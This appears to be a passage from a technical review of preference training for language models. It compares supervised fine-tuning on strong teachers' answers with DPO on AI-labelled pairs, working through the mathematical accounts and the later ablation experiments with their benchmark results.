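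The runs that used GPT-4 for both answers and feedback come closer to testing that, because GPT-4 wrote part of every pair. SFT's lead mostly disappears in those runs. There is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4's answers were more useful than its labels alone, but weaker evidence that DPO did any harm once those answers were available.

Sharma and colleagues got their best results by pairing a teacher response with a student response, and they describe this as the most favourable setting for AI feedback. That seems right with GPT-3.5 as teacher. With GPT-4 as teacher, however, the critic would probably prefer GPT-4's answer on most prompts, so the student would learn little from the labels except to write more like GPT-4, which SFT had already taught it. A critic that chose among several of the student's own answers, as in Cui and colleagues' test with UltraLM, would provide different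 information. Sharma and colleagues' code has an option for pairing two student responses, but they do not report using it after GPT-4 SFT.

Tuning probably favoured SFT. The team tried three learning rates for SFT, trained most models for up to nine epochs and kept the best checkpoint. For DPO they used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a $\beta$ of 0.05 for every base model, without giving a reason, and chose among three checkpoints. Each SFT score was the best of about nine candidates, and each DPO score was the best of three. If the team chose checkpoints by their AlpacaEval scores, luck alone could give SFT an advantage of about one point. (For candidates of equal quality with independent errors, the best of nine lies on average 1.5 standard errors above the mean, and the best of three 0.85.) A poorly chosen learning rate could lower DPO's scores by more than that, especially as the right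 rate may differ between Llama and Mixtral. SFT may not have been fully tuned either. The example commands in the code documentation train Mistral at 10⁻⁶, the highest rate in the SFT sweep, so an even higher rate might have worked better.

The effect of the length limits is harder to assess. The team cut every prompt to 256 tokens, then cut the response so that the total fit within 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words. They give no reason, although shorter texts save memory and time. Any long answers from GPT-4 would have lost their endings, which should hurt GPT-4 SFT in particular, since its whole advantage comes from the text of those answers. But the limit may also have held back DPO, which lengthened Tülu 2's answers and may have raised its scores from the judge that way, because a student trained only on short responses has less chance to learn to write longer ones.

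Giving only 10% of the prompts to SFT could have put the feedback runs at a disadvantage. The evidence that 10% is enough comes from Llama 7B, one of the weaker base models. If Mistral or Yi keeps improving with more SFT data, DPO started from a weaker student model than necessary.

Longer training does not seem to explain why SFT did better, at least for Mistral 7B. SFT trained on 46,000 answers for three epochs, or about 138,000 examples, while DPO trained on 41,000 pairs for three epochs, or nearly 250,000 responses.

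Together, these choices somewhat favour SFT over feedback. They could plausibly explain a lead of a few points, or hide a small further gain from feedback after GPT-4 SFT. They are less likely to explain the roughly 20 points that Mistral 7B gained from a better teacher, because the prompts, loss and tuning were nearly the same on both sides of that comparison.

### The missing combination and later work

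The team's conclusion about the gap between teacher and critic depends on finding that GPT-4's feedback helped after GPT-3.5 SFT but hardly helped after GPT-4 SFT. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as teacher closes that gap, but it also produces a better student, which may have less left to learn from any critic.

Using GPT-3.5 as both teacher and critic would help to separate these explanations. If the gain depends on the critic being stronger than the teacher, this feedback should add little. A gain of ten points would need another explanation. Sharma and colleagues used only GPT-4 and Claude as critics, so their experiments do not answer this question.

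*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) provides some evidence on weaker critics, which it calls teachers. It used OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, to provide feedback for students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The students did about as well as with human feedback, and sometimes better. In some comparisons on the 1.3-billion-parameter student, OPT-125M's feedback worked better than GPT-4's.

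Preference training can evidently work without a critic stronger than the student, so a strong critic is unlikely to explain every gain from AI feedback. However, these experiments do not test whether SFT on GPT-4's answers would have worked even better, so they do not refute the main result of Sharma and colleagues. The OPT models were also weak students by the standards of 2024.

No published replication seems to run all four combinations with newer models. Later writers have mostly cited the finding. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview of training methods, presents it as a sign that the benefits of AI feedback may come from better data rather than from reinforcement learning.

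A replication would be valuable because the result depends on how far ahead of the student the teacher is. In early 2024 GPT-4 was far ahead of every student in the experiment, so its answers were well worth copying. A developer whose student is already close to the best available teacher can't make the same swap, and feedback on the student's own responses may be one of the few ways left to improve that student.

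### How far the authors extend their claim

In the abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from AI feedback "virtually entirely" to the use of a weaker teacher. Elsewhere they say "partly", and in the conclusion they write that the gains "might be an artifact" of the mismatch. The milder versions fit the evidence better, because the experiments cover one prompt set, one main training method and one test, and a tie with GPT-4 SFT doesn't rule out a small real benefit from feedback.

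Their summary states the claim more narrowly than the abstract does. They say that replacing people with a model in the procedure developed for human feedback may give worse results, and cost more, than using that model in another way. They think AI feedback could still be worthwhile if the preference data contain good enough responses and the critic's labels are accurate. They use a small simulation to illustrate the need for good responses.

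The final version adds that alignment involves more than following instructions, and that AI feedback might be a cheap way to encourage safe behaviour. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers on general requests, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about whether AI feedback encourages safe behaviour. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests might still find preference labels more useful than a strong model's answers.

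Evidence supports the team's warning against extending the result to human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues, among others, had already documented gains from human feedback training over SFT on human-written answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people often write worse answers than the ones they prefer. If so, SFT on human answers also uses a weak teacher, and human rankings can improve on it even though GPT-4's labels could not improve on GPT-4's answers.

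## Mathematical accounts of when imitation is enough

Sharma and colleagues found that SFT on a strong model's answers could match or beat preference training, even though preference training directly optimized for what the judge rewarded. Several mathematical results help explain this, and some also describe conditions under which preference training should make a student better than its teacher. Each result holds exactly only for systems much simpler than a language model.

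### A choice among 100 actions

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a bandit problem, in which a learner picks one action from a fixed list and receives a reward. They rank 100 actions by true reward. The teacher mostly picks actions near the 80th percentile, and the student mostly picks actions near the 40th.

For SFT, they fit a policy (a probability for each action) to 500,000 of the teacher's picks. For feedback, they draw 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, label each pair using the true reward and fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to the labels. They then compute the best policy directly by multiplying the student's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ with $\beta = 0.1$, so the reinforcement learning step works perfectly. SFT still earns the higher average reward. Feedback improves the student but leaves it well below the teacher, because the pairs contain hardly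 any of the best actions and feedback can't reinforce actions the student doesn't try.

A simplified version gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that the student's picks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 actions, and that the reward rises evenly from 0 to 2.5 along the list. Multiplying a bell curve by $\exp(r/\beta)$ moves its centre by

$$\frac{\text{slope of the reward}\times\text{variance}}{\beta} = \frac{0.025 \times 100}{0.1} = 25.$$

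The student moves from 40 to 65, still short of 80. With a standard deviation of 5, it would move by only about 6. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would in theory double the original shift from 25 to 50, enough to pass 80, but the reward model would have almost no data on the actions that matter most. Among the million actions in the pairs, action 80 would appear about 13 times and action 90 probably never. Sharma and colleagues give the same reason for not lowering $\beta$ further, which is that the student would start to exploit errors in the learned reward.

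The result could reverse if the student's samples included enough actions above the 80th percentile. A second round of feedback can make this happen. In the simplified version, new pairs from the improved student would centre on 65, and another shift of 25 would move the student past the teacher.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated rounds of training can succeed without a teacher. The student gives a number as its answer, drawn from a bell curve around its current best guess, and loses reward in proportion to the squared error. After $t$ exact rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is $\beta/(\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2)$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the student's first answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 0.05$, half the error remains after one round and a tenth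 after nine. The proof requires an accurate critic and data that give every possible answer some probability. In practice, the bandit's student falls far short of that coverage.

Feedback might also outperform SFT by making the model more consistent. SFT copies the teacher's full distribution of actions, including the poor ones, while feedback with a small $\beta$ concentrates on a few high-scoring actions. How much this helps depends on the metric, because one terrible answer can greatly lower an average reward but counts as only one loss in a win rate.

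However, the bandit doesn't closely match the experiments it is meant to explain. Its feedback pairs contain only the student's actions, while the language-model pairs also contained a teacher's responses, so poor exploration can't easily explain why DPO added so little when that teacher was GPT-4.

### The policy that DPO aims for

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula that covers pairs from any source. For a given prompt, $\pi_w(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is the chosen response in a pair, and $\pi_l(y)$ is the probability that it is the rejected one. The main assumption is that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from these two distributions.

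Take two particular responses, $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. Among pairs that contain both, the share in which $a$ wins is

$$p = \frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\big(\rho(a)-\rho(b)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}.$$

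On these pairs, the DPO loss has the same form as the soft-label loss for a reward model. It is smallest when the student's implied probability that $a$ wins equals $p$, which requires $\beta\,[h_\theta(a) - h_\theta(b)] = \rho(a) - \rho(b)$. Setting $\beta h_\theta(y)$ equal to $\rho(y)$ plus a constant satisfies this for all pairs at once. Since $h_\theta$ is the log of the student's probability over the reference model's, the best policy is

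$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

This is Theorem 4.3 of Pan and colleagues, who derive it by setting a derivative to zero. They stress that it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. The shorter derivation shows that this is because independence already makes the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\rho$ as the reward.

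If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the best policy is $\pi_w$. SFT on the chosen responses has the same target, because its loss is smallest when the student's distribution matches that of the data. In this case preference training amounts to imitation, and SFT is a simpler way to do it. Pan and colleagues take this as support for their view that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, and they think it unreasonable to expect a student to end up much better than those responses.

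But few developers train with $\beta = 1$. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range. At $\beta = 0.1$, with rejected responses from the reference model, the formula becomes $\pi_w^{10}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{9}$, which can differ greatly from $\pi_w$.

### A good response and a bad one

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one good and one bad. The reference model gives the good one with probability 0.7, the source of the chosen responses gives it with probability 0.6, and the source of the rejected responses gives it with probability 0.5. Both sources are worse than the student already is.

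SFT on the chosen source lowers the student's probability of giving the good response from 0.7 to 0.6. For DPO, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ for the good response and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ for the bad one. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of the good response by $(1.2/0.8)^{10} \approx 58$. This raises the odds from $7:3$ to about $135:1$, a probability of about 0.99.

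Other sources give very different results. The table shows the probability of the good response after training, starting from 0.7 each time.

| Chosen source | Rejected source | SFT on chosen | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 (reference model) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 (reference model) | 0.80 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |

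Writing $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ for $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log of the odds, and using each $\pi$ for the probability of the good response, one line produces all the DPO results:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\operatorname{logit}(\pi_w) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_l)\big].$$

SFT helps only if the chosen source is better than the student. DPO helps whenever the chosen source is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student. A small $\beta$ magnifies the difference between the two sources, including when the chosen source is the worse one. This is why the third row ends at 0.03 even though its teacher is only slightly worse than the student.

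The quality of the rejected source matters as much here as the quality of the chosen source. Pan and colleagues argue that it usually matters less. Their reason is that two rejected sources can differ greatly on responses the chosen source almost never gives, and the result will change little because the ratio is close to zero for those responses either way. This is a fair point about a language model, which has a vast number of possible responses, but it doesn't apply when there are only two.

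With many responses, the formula also favors whatever distinguishes the chosen source from the rejected one, which need not be quality. If the chosen source gives one answer 50% of the time and the rejected source gives it 10% of the time, the ratio is 5. An odd answer that the chosen source gives 1% of the time and the rejected source 0.01% of the time has a ratio of 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odd answer gains a factor of $20^{10}$, about ten trillion, relative to the common one. The formula could therefore amplify a strong teacher's verbal habits as easily as its knowledge.

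### Rejected responses from the current student

Pan and colleagues also consider a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the student generates new rejected responses throughout training. They prove that this is approximately SFT on the chosen responses when $\beta$ is small (Theorem 4.5).

The argument starts from the DPO step, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, with the weight $w = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_l) - h_\theta(y_w)]\big)$. When $\beta$ is small, the number inside $\sigma$ is close to zero and $w$ is close to ½ for every pair. The pushes on the rejected responses then average out, because those responses are a random sample of what the student writes:

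$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

What remains is the push towards the chosen responses, which is the SFT step at half strength times $\beta$. Keeping the next term in the approximation adds a weak pull towards the reference model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

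At the start of training, the student and the reference model are identical, so $w$ is ½ and the first step is exactly an SFT step for any $\beta$. The approximation can get worse later, because $h_\theta$ adds up over the tokens in a response. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token chosen response by 0.1, $h_\theta$ reaches 20. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no change in the rejected response, $w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.12. DPO then largely stops learning from that pair, while SFT would continue.

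The formula for the best policy also shows where this kind of training settles. Putting the student itself in place of $\pi_l$ and solving for it gives

$$\pi_\theta(y) \;\propto\; \pi_w(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this is a blend of ten parts teacher to one part reference model. In the two-response example, a chosen source at 0.6 brings the student to 0.61, whereas it brought the student to 0.03 when the rejected responses came from the frozen reference model. As the student approaches the teacher, its new rejected responses become more like the chosen ones, leaving less difference to magnify. Frozen rejected responses don't change, so training keeps pushing the student. Pan and colleagues compared this version of DPO with further SFT on a language model and found nearly identical scores.

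This could explain why DPO had little effect after GPT-4 SFT. If GPT-4's answer won most of the pairs, DPO began as little more than further SFT on GPT-4's answers. At Sharma and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.05, the formula's endpoint is $\pi_w^{20}/\pi_{\text{ref}}^{19}$, which goes well beyond imitation, but their runs were short and may have stopped long before DPO and SFT diverged.

### Good responses that are missing from the data

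The formula for DPO's best policy is useful only if good responses appear in the pairs. Pan and colleagues prove that if a high-reward response has zero probability of appearing in the data, a DPO step doesn't change the policy's probability of producing it (Theorem 4.1). This is the most extreme form of the bandit's exploration problem. A stronger teacher is an obvious remedy because it can supply the missing responses.

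Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors and much of this analysis with Pan's, note that the DPO loss depends only on responses that can appear in the data. If one policy minimises the loss, so does any policy with the same relative probabilities for those responses, whatever probabilities it gives to other responses. The loss can therefore reach its minimum while the student gives much of its probability to bad responses that no one compared.

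Theorem 4.1 rests on the strong assumption that each response is updated separately, as if the student were a table with one entry per response. Even in such a table, probabilities have to add up to one, so the probabilities of unseen responses rise or fall together when those of seen responses change, and only the ratios among the unseen ones stay fixed. The larger problem is that a language model's responses share parameters. A 200-token answer to a new prompt will almost never appear word for word in the training data, so the theorem, taken literally, would mean that DPO can't improve answers to new prompts.

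Kim and colleagues tested how a single training update affects other responses. After an update on one pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. After an update on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to the same kind of spillover between pairs. So a student can learn about responses it never saw, but the side effects are hard to predict.

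### Two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues study a model in which everything the student learns carries over to new inputs. It is a form of logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct label depends on which side of a plane it falls. A vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the plane represents the truth, and a vector $\theta$ represents each model in the same way. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°. The symbol $\alpha$ denotes the cosine of this angle.

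A student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels $y_c$ of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to the labels $y_r$ of a weaker teacher, $\theta_r$. The loss is $-[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)]$, and each training example moves the student by a multiple of $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. When the teachers agree, nothing happens. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the better teacher is right more often. On average, the student moves in the direction

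$$v_\Delta = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The component of $v_\Delta$ along the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, however bad both are.

That isn't quite enough for the student to improve, because $v_\Delta$ also contains the teachers' errors. Geng and colleagues prove that training helps with high probability, given enough dimensions and suitable training settings, if

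$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle \;>\; 0.$$

The paper calls this condition C1. The student's error, $e_0$, is the part of its unit-length vector at right angles to the truth, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of $v_\Delta$. The useful signal is $(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)$, the gap between the teachers times the student's room for improvement. The inner product $\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle$ measures how far training would reinforce mistakes the student already makes. Errors that both teachers share cancel out in $v_\Delta$. The dangerous errors are those that the student has and that the chosen teacher has more strongly than the rejected one.

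In high dimensions, errors in random directions are nearly at right angles, so their inner product is usually close to zero. For an 80% accurate student and teachers at 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs satisfy C1 once the dimension $d$ exceeds 2,000. The required dimension grows quickly with the student's accuracy, and their formula gives about 480,000 for a 95% accurate student with the same teachers.

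The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all three models' errors are at right angles to one another, the 80% student can reach only 80.2% on its average path. Training past that point makes the student worse, and in the long run it approaches $v_\Delta$, which is 57% accurate and worse than either teacher. The student can improve much more if the teachers make the same kind of mistake and the weaker one just makes more of it. The errors then mostly cancel, and the student peaks at about 87%. Two models of different sizes from one family may be closer to this case, which could help explain why Geng and colleagues' language-model experiments with such pairs went well.

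### The assumptions that decide the answer

These results are mathematically compatible and conflict only in interpretation. Pan and colleagues' formula allows a student to surpass its teacher, and in the two-response example this happens for the same reason as in Geng and colleagues' theorem, because training follows the difference between two sources. Pan and colleagues emphasise cases in which the chosen responses limit the student's performance, while Geng and colleagues emphasise cases in which they don't.

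Coverage explains most of the difference between the bandit and the logistic regression. The bandit's student rarely tries the best actions. Logistic regression has only two labels, so the right answer is always available and the student only has to learn when to give it. Open-ended writing is probably closer to the bandit, and a multiple-choice question is closer to the logistic regression. A teacher's text should therefore matter most when the student would rarely produce a good answer by itself.

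The independence assumption is less realistic when a critic compares two responses from one source, because whether a response wins depends on the other response. Suppose the source gives a good and a bad response equally often, and the critic scores the good one three points higher, so that it wins 95% of direct comparisons. DPO on the actual pairs recovers the full three points. Applying the formula to the overall frequencies of chosen and rejected responses, as if they were independent, still favors the good response but gives a gap of only about two points. Independence is more plausible when one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, as in Geng and colleagues' main language-model recipe.

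The value of $\beta$ determines whether DPO's endpoint is imitation or goes far beyond it, but papers define $\beta$ differently. Geng and colleagues' version of DPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so the values of 5 and 10 they tried can't be compared directly with 0.1. The chosen responses in their best dataset averaged about 700 tokens, which makes a $\beta$ of 5 act roughly like 0.007 in the standard loss. At such values the formula's endpoint is so extreme that no sensible run would reach it, and the length of training matters more than $\beta$. Their theorem has no $\beta$ or reference model and relies entirely on stopping early.

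Generalisation between prompts may be the most important assumption, and it can reverse the result on identical data. Suppose the 80% student learns from the same two teachers but stores a separate answer for each prompt. It would adopt the better teacher's answer wherever the teachers disagree and keep its own elsewhere. If, for simplicity, the three models' errors are independent, the teachers disagree on 46% of prompts, and the better one is right and the other wrong on 28% of all prompts. The student's accuracy on the training prompts would therefore fall from 80% to about 71%, while its answers to new prompts would not change. The student gains from weak teachers only if it extracts a general direction from many noisy comparisons instead of memorising each one, and no theorem here establishes how far language models do that.

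## Experiments that vary one part of the training data

Since 2025, several teams have held most of a training run fixed and changed only the source of the SFT answers, the quality of the responses in the preference pairs, or whether the student wrote those responses. These experiments test the mathematical accounts on real language models, most of which are newer than the student models that Sharma and colleagues trained.

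### Three teachers for the same prompts

*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared three teachers for a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B and the January and May 2025 versions of DeepSeek-R1 each wrote solutions to the same set of prompts for SFT.

| Student's score on | Taught by QwQ-32B | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 (January) | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 (May) |
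|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 62.7 | 67.7 | 73.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 53.1 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench V5 (programming) | 44.4 | 50.9 | 53.1 |

The May version of DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest teacher, and its student did best on every test. Su and colleagues write that QwQ-32B gave the weakest results, but its student beat the January student on AIME 2025 by about three points, or one problem out of 30. The order of the two weaker teachers is therefore uncertain. The May student was an early version of the team's own SFT model, and its training may have differed from the others' in small ways.

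Replacing the January teacher with the May one added 5.8, 14.6 and 2.2 points on the three tests. In the final recipe, reinforcement learning after SFT, with rewards from automatic checks of the answers, added 7.6, 5.5 and 3.1 points on the same tests. The better teacher thus raised scores about as much as a stage of reinforcement learning did. If the team had used the January version for SFT and the May version only for a later stage, they could easily have credited that stage's method with a gain of this size.

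A strong model, the January version of DeepSeek-R1, also influenced the choice of maths problems for the reinforcement learning stage, though it supplied neither text nor grades. The team had it attempt each problem 16 times and kept only the problems on which most attempts passed the check.

A better teacher may offer more than correct answers. In a separate test, Su and colleagues compared SFT on only correct solutions with SFT on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. On easy training problems, the mixture lowered the student's AIME 2024 score from 45.0 to 40.2. On hard problems, it raised the score from 45.6 to 47.3, a difference of half a problem. Wrong solutions to hard problems seem to do little harm, perhaps because much of their reasoning is still useful.

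### Better responses or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues' theory suggests that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. They tested this on the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT, using 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they gathered five responses from existing datasets and Mistral-family models, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked them from best to worst. All their scores are averages over three training runs. Before DPO, the Tülu model scored 12.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0.

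When the best response was always the chosen one, changing the rejected response from second-best to worst raised the student's score only from 33.6 to 36.5. When the worst response was always the rejected one, changing the chosen response from second-worst to best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. But a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects.

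| Change to the pairs | Average score of chosen responses | Average quality gap | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better responses, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better responses, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

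Using better responses while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected responses nearly constant raised AlpacaEval scores by 8.7 and 7.1 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same raised them by 1.4 and 0.8 points. These changes in reward-model score differed in size, but better responses also helped more per point. Each point of reward-model score added 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval when it came from better responses, and 0.3 to 0.9 when it came from a wider gap.

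Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap at what they call constant chosen quality. But the chosen responses in the wider-gap data also scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher on average, which probably explains much of the gain.

The reward model and AlpacaEval's judge may both score the same style of writing highly, which would exaggerate the effect of quality on AlpacaEval. But better responses also raised scores on tests without a judge, by 1.4 and 3.0 points on MMLU and by 1.9 and 3.1 on IFEval. A wider gap never added more than 0.9 points on these tests. The result may not extend to chosen responses that are worse than the student's own. Pan and colleagues did not set out to study that case, but Geng and colleagues did, and found that the gap can matter more there.

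### How much of the gain SFT can account for

If DPO works mainly through the chosen responses, SFT on those responses should give most of the same gain. Pan and colleagues compared SFT on the best responses with the online DPO in their theory, where the student keeps writing new rejected responses. The table also includes their ordinary DPO run, which used the same chosen responses and always used the worst of the five as the rejected response.

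| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 | 74.3 | 62.1 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 61.6 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Ordinary DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 64.8 |

On AlpacaEval, the share of online DPO's gain that SFT reached was

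$$\frac{35.8-12.7}{37.6-12.7} = \frac{23.1}{24.9} \approx 93\%.$$

The share was 92% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 93% on GSM8K. Scores on IFEval and MMLU barely changed under either method, so a share would not be meaningful there. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations, SFT reached 95% of the AlpacaEval gain.

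The SFT in this comparison still relied on feedback, because the reward model had picked the best of five responses to train on. The quality of the chosen responses matters a great deal. SFT on UltraFeedback's original chosen responses made Zephyr's student worse, but here SFT on a newer, better selection nearly tripled the student's score. The 93% figure means that once a critic has picked good text to imitate, pushing the student away from its own responses adds little.

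Ordinary DPO improved scores more than SFT did. SFT achieved 97% of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval, but only 75% on GSM8K and 67% on TruthfulQA, and it produced none of DPO's gains of about three points on IFEval and MMLU. The contrast with bad responses evidently helped on the other four tests. This is consistent with the mathematical account, in which DPO with fixed rejected responses can go well beyond imitation. When the rejected response was the second-best instead of the worst, DPO's advantage over SFT shrank on all four and disappeared on GSM8K.

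Sharma and colleagues tested only on AlpacaEval, which on its own would not have shown most of this benefit. However, Pan and colleagues report only one learning rate for SFT, and better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

### Responses from the student itself

Pan and colleagues' version of online DPO always treats the student's response as the rejected one, however good it is. A critic that compares several of the student's responses can instead identify the good ones, so that training makes them more likely.

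*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, February 2024) describes an early method of this kind. During training, the current student wrote two responses to a prompt, a language model chose the better one, and a DPO-style loss updated the student. In human evaluations on several tasks, this method beat both RLHF and preference training on a fixed dataset. Because people did the scoring, the result can't come from a judge that shares the feedback model's preferences.

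Pan and colleagues tried a small dose of on-policy data. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the student wrote eight responses and the reward model picked the best of them. According to their algorithm, this response replaced the rejected one, unless it scored higher than the chosen response, in which case it became the new chosen response. (Their main text mentions only rejected responses.)

With the best chosen responses, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20%. This is about 3.5 points higher than the score from SFT on the best responses. GSM8K rose by up to 1.4 points, but TruthfulQA fell by about two points.

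When the chosen responses were of medium quality, the scores with on-policy data were 27.7 and 27.4, compared with a reported 25.8 without it. That baseline appears to come from a different run, because all five of its test scores match those of the run that used the second-worst responses as the chosen ones. The run with medium-quality chosen responses scored 26.7, which would make the gain one point or less. With either baseline, on-policy data helped much less when the rest of the data was weak.

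In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several students entirely on one kind of data or the other. All the prompts came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled all the pairs, so only the source of the responses changed. The scores are again from length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0.

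| Student | Before DPO | After DPO on UltraFeedback's responses | After DPO on its own responses | Share of comparisons won by its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the student's response to one from UltraFeedback. (The written definition of this score reverses the two sources, but only this reading fits the algorithm and the conclusions.) Each student learned more from the source whose responses PairRM preferred more often, which may explain the difference.

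A second round of DPO changed the result for Zephyr. After a first round on UltraFeedback's responses, a second round on Zephyr's own responses raised its score by 12.5 points to 33.3, while a second round on UltraFeedback's responses raised it by only 3.0. When both rounds used Zephyr's own responses, it scored only 19.2. Zephyr seems to have needed to train on better text from other models before feedback on its own text became useful.

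Sun and colleagues describe these as two stages, in which a student first needs diverse responses to learn what the critic prefers and later needs good ones. They also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3 to check that on-policy sampling was not the only difference.

| Zephyr's gain from a round of DPO | UltraFeedback's responses | Llama-3's responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
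| First round | +12.7 | +5.4 | +5.6 |
| Second round, after one on UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +8.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses helped much less than UltraFeedback's, although they were better on average. A stronger model is therefore not always the better source of preference pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the diversity of UltraFeedback's responses. It could also be due to a larger difference in quality between the two responses in each pair, because models of very different strength wrote UltraFeedback's responses, whereas two samples from Llama-3 are often about equally good.

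In the second round, length-controlled scores were higher with Llama-3's responses than with UltraFeedback's, and highest with Zephyr's own. The gap between Zephyr's and Llama-3's responses suggests that on-policy data helps beyond the quality of the text, but this gap depends on the correction for length. Without it, the scores after the second round were 37.0 with Llama-3's responses and 36.9 with Zephyr's own.

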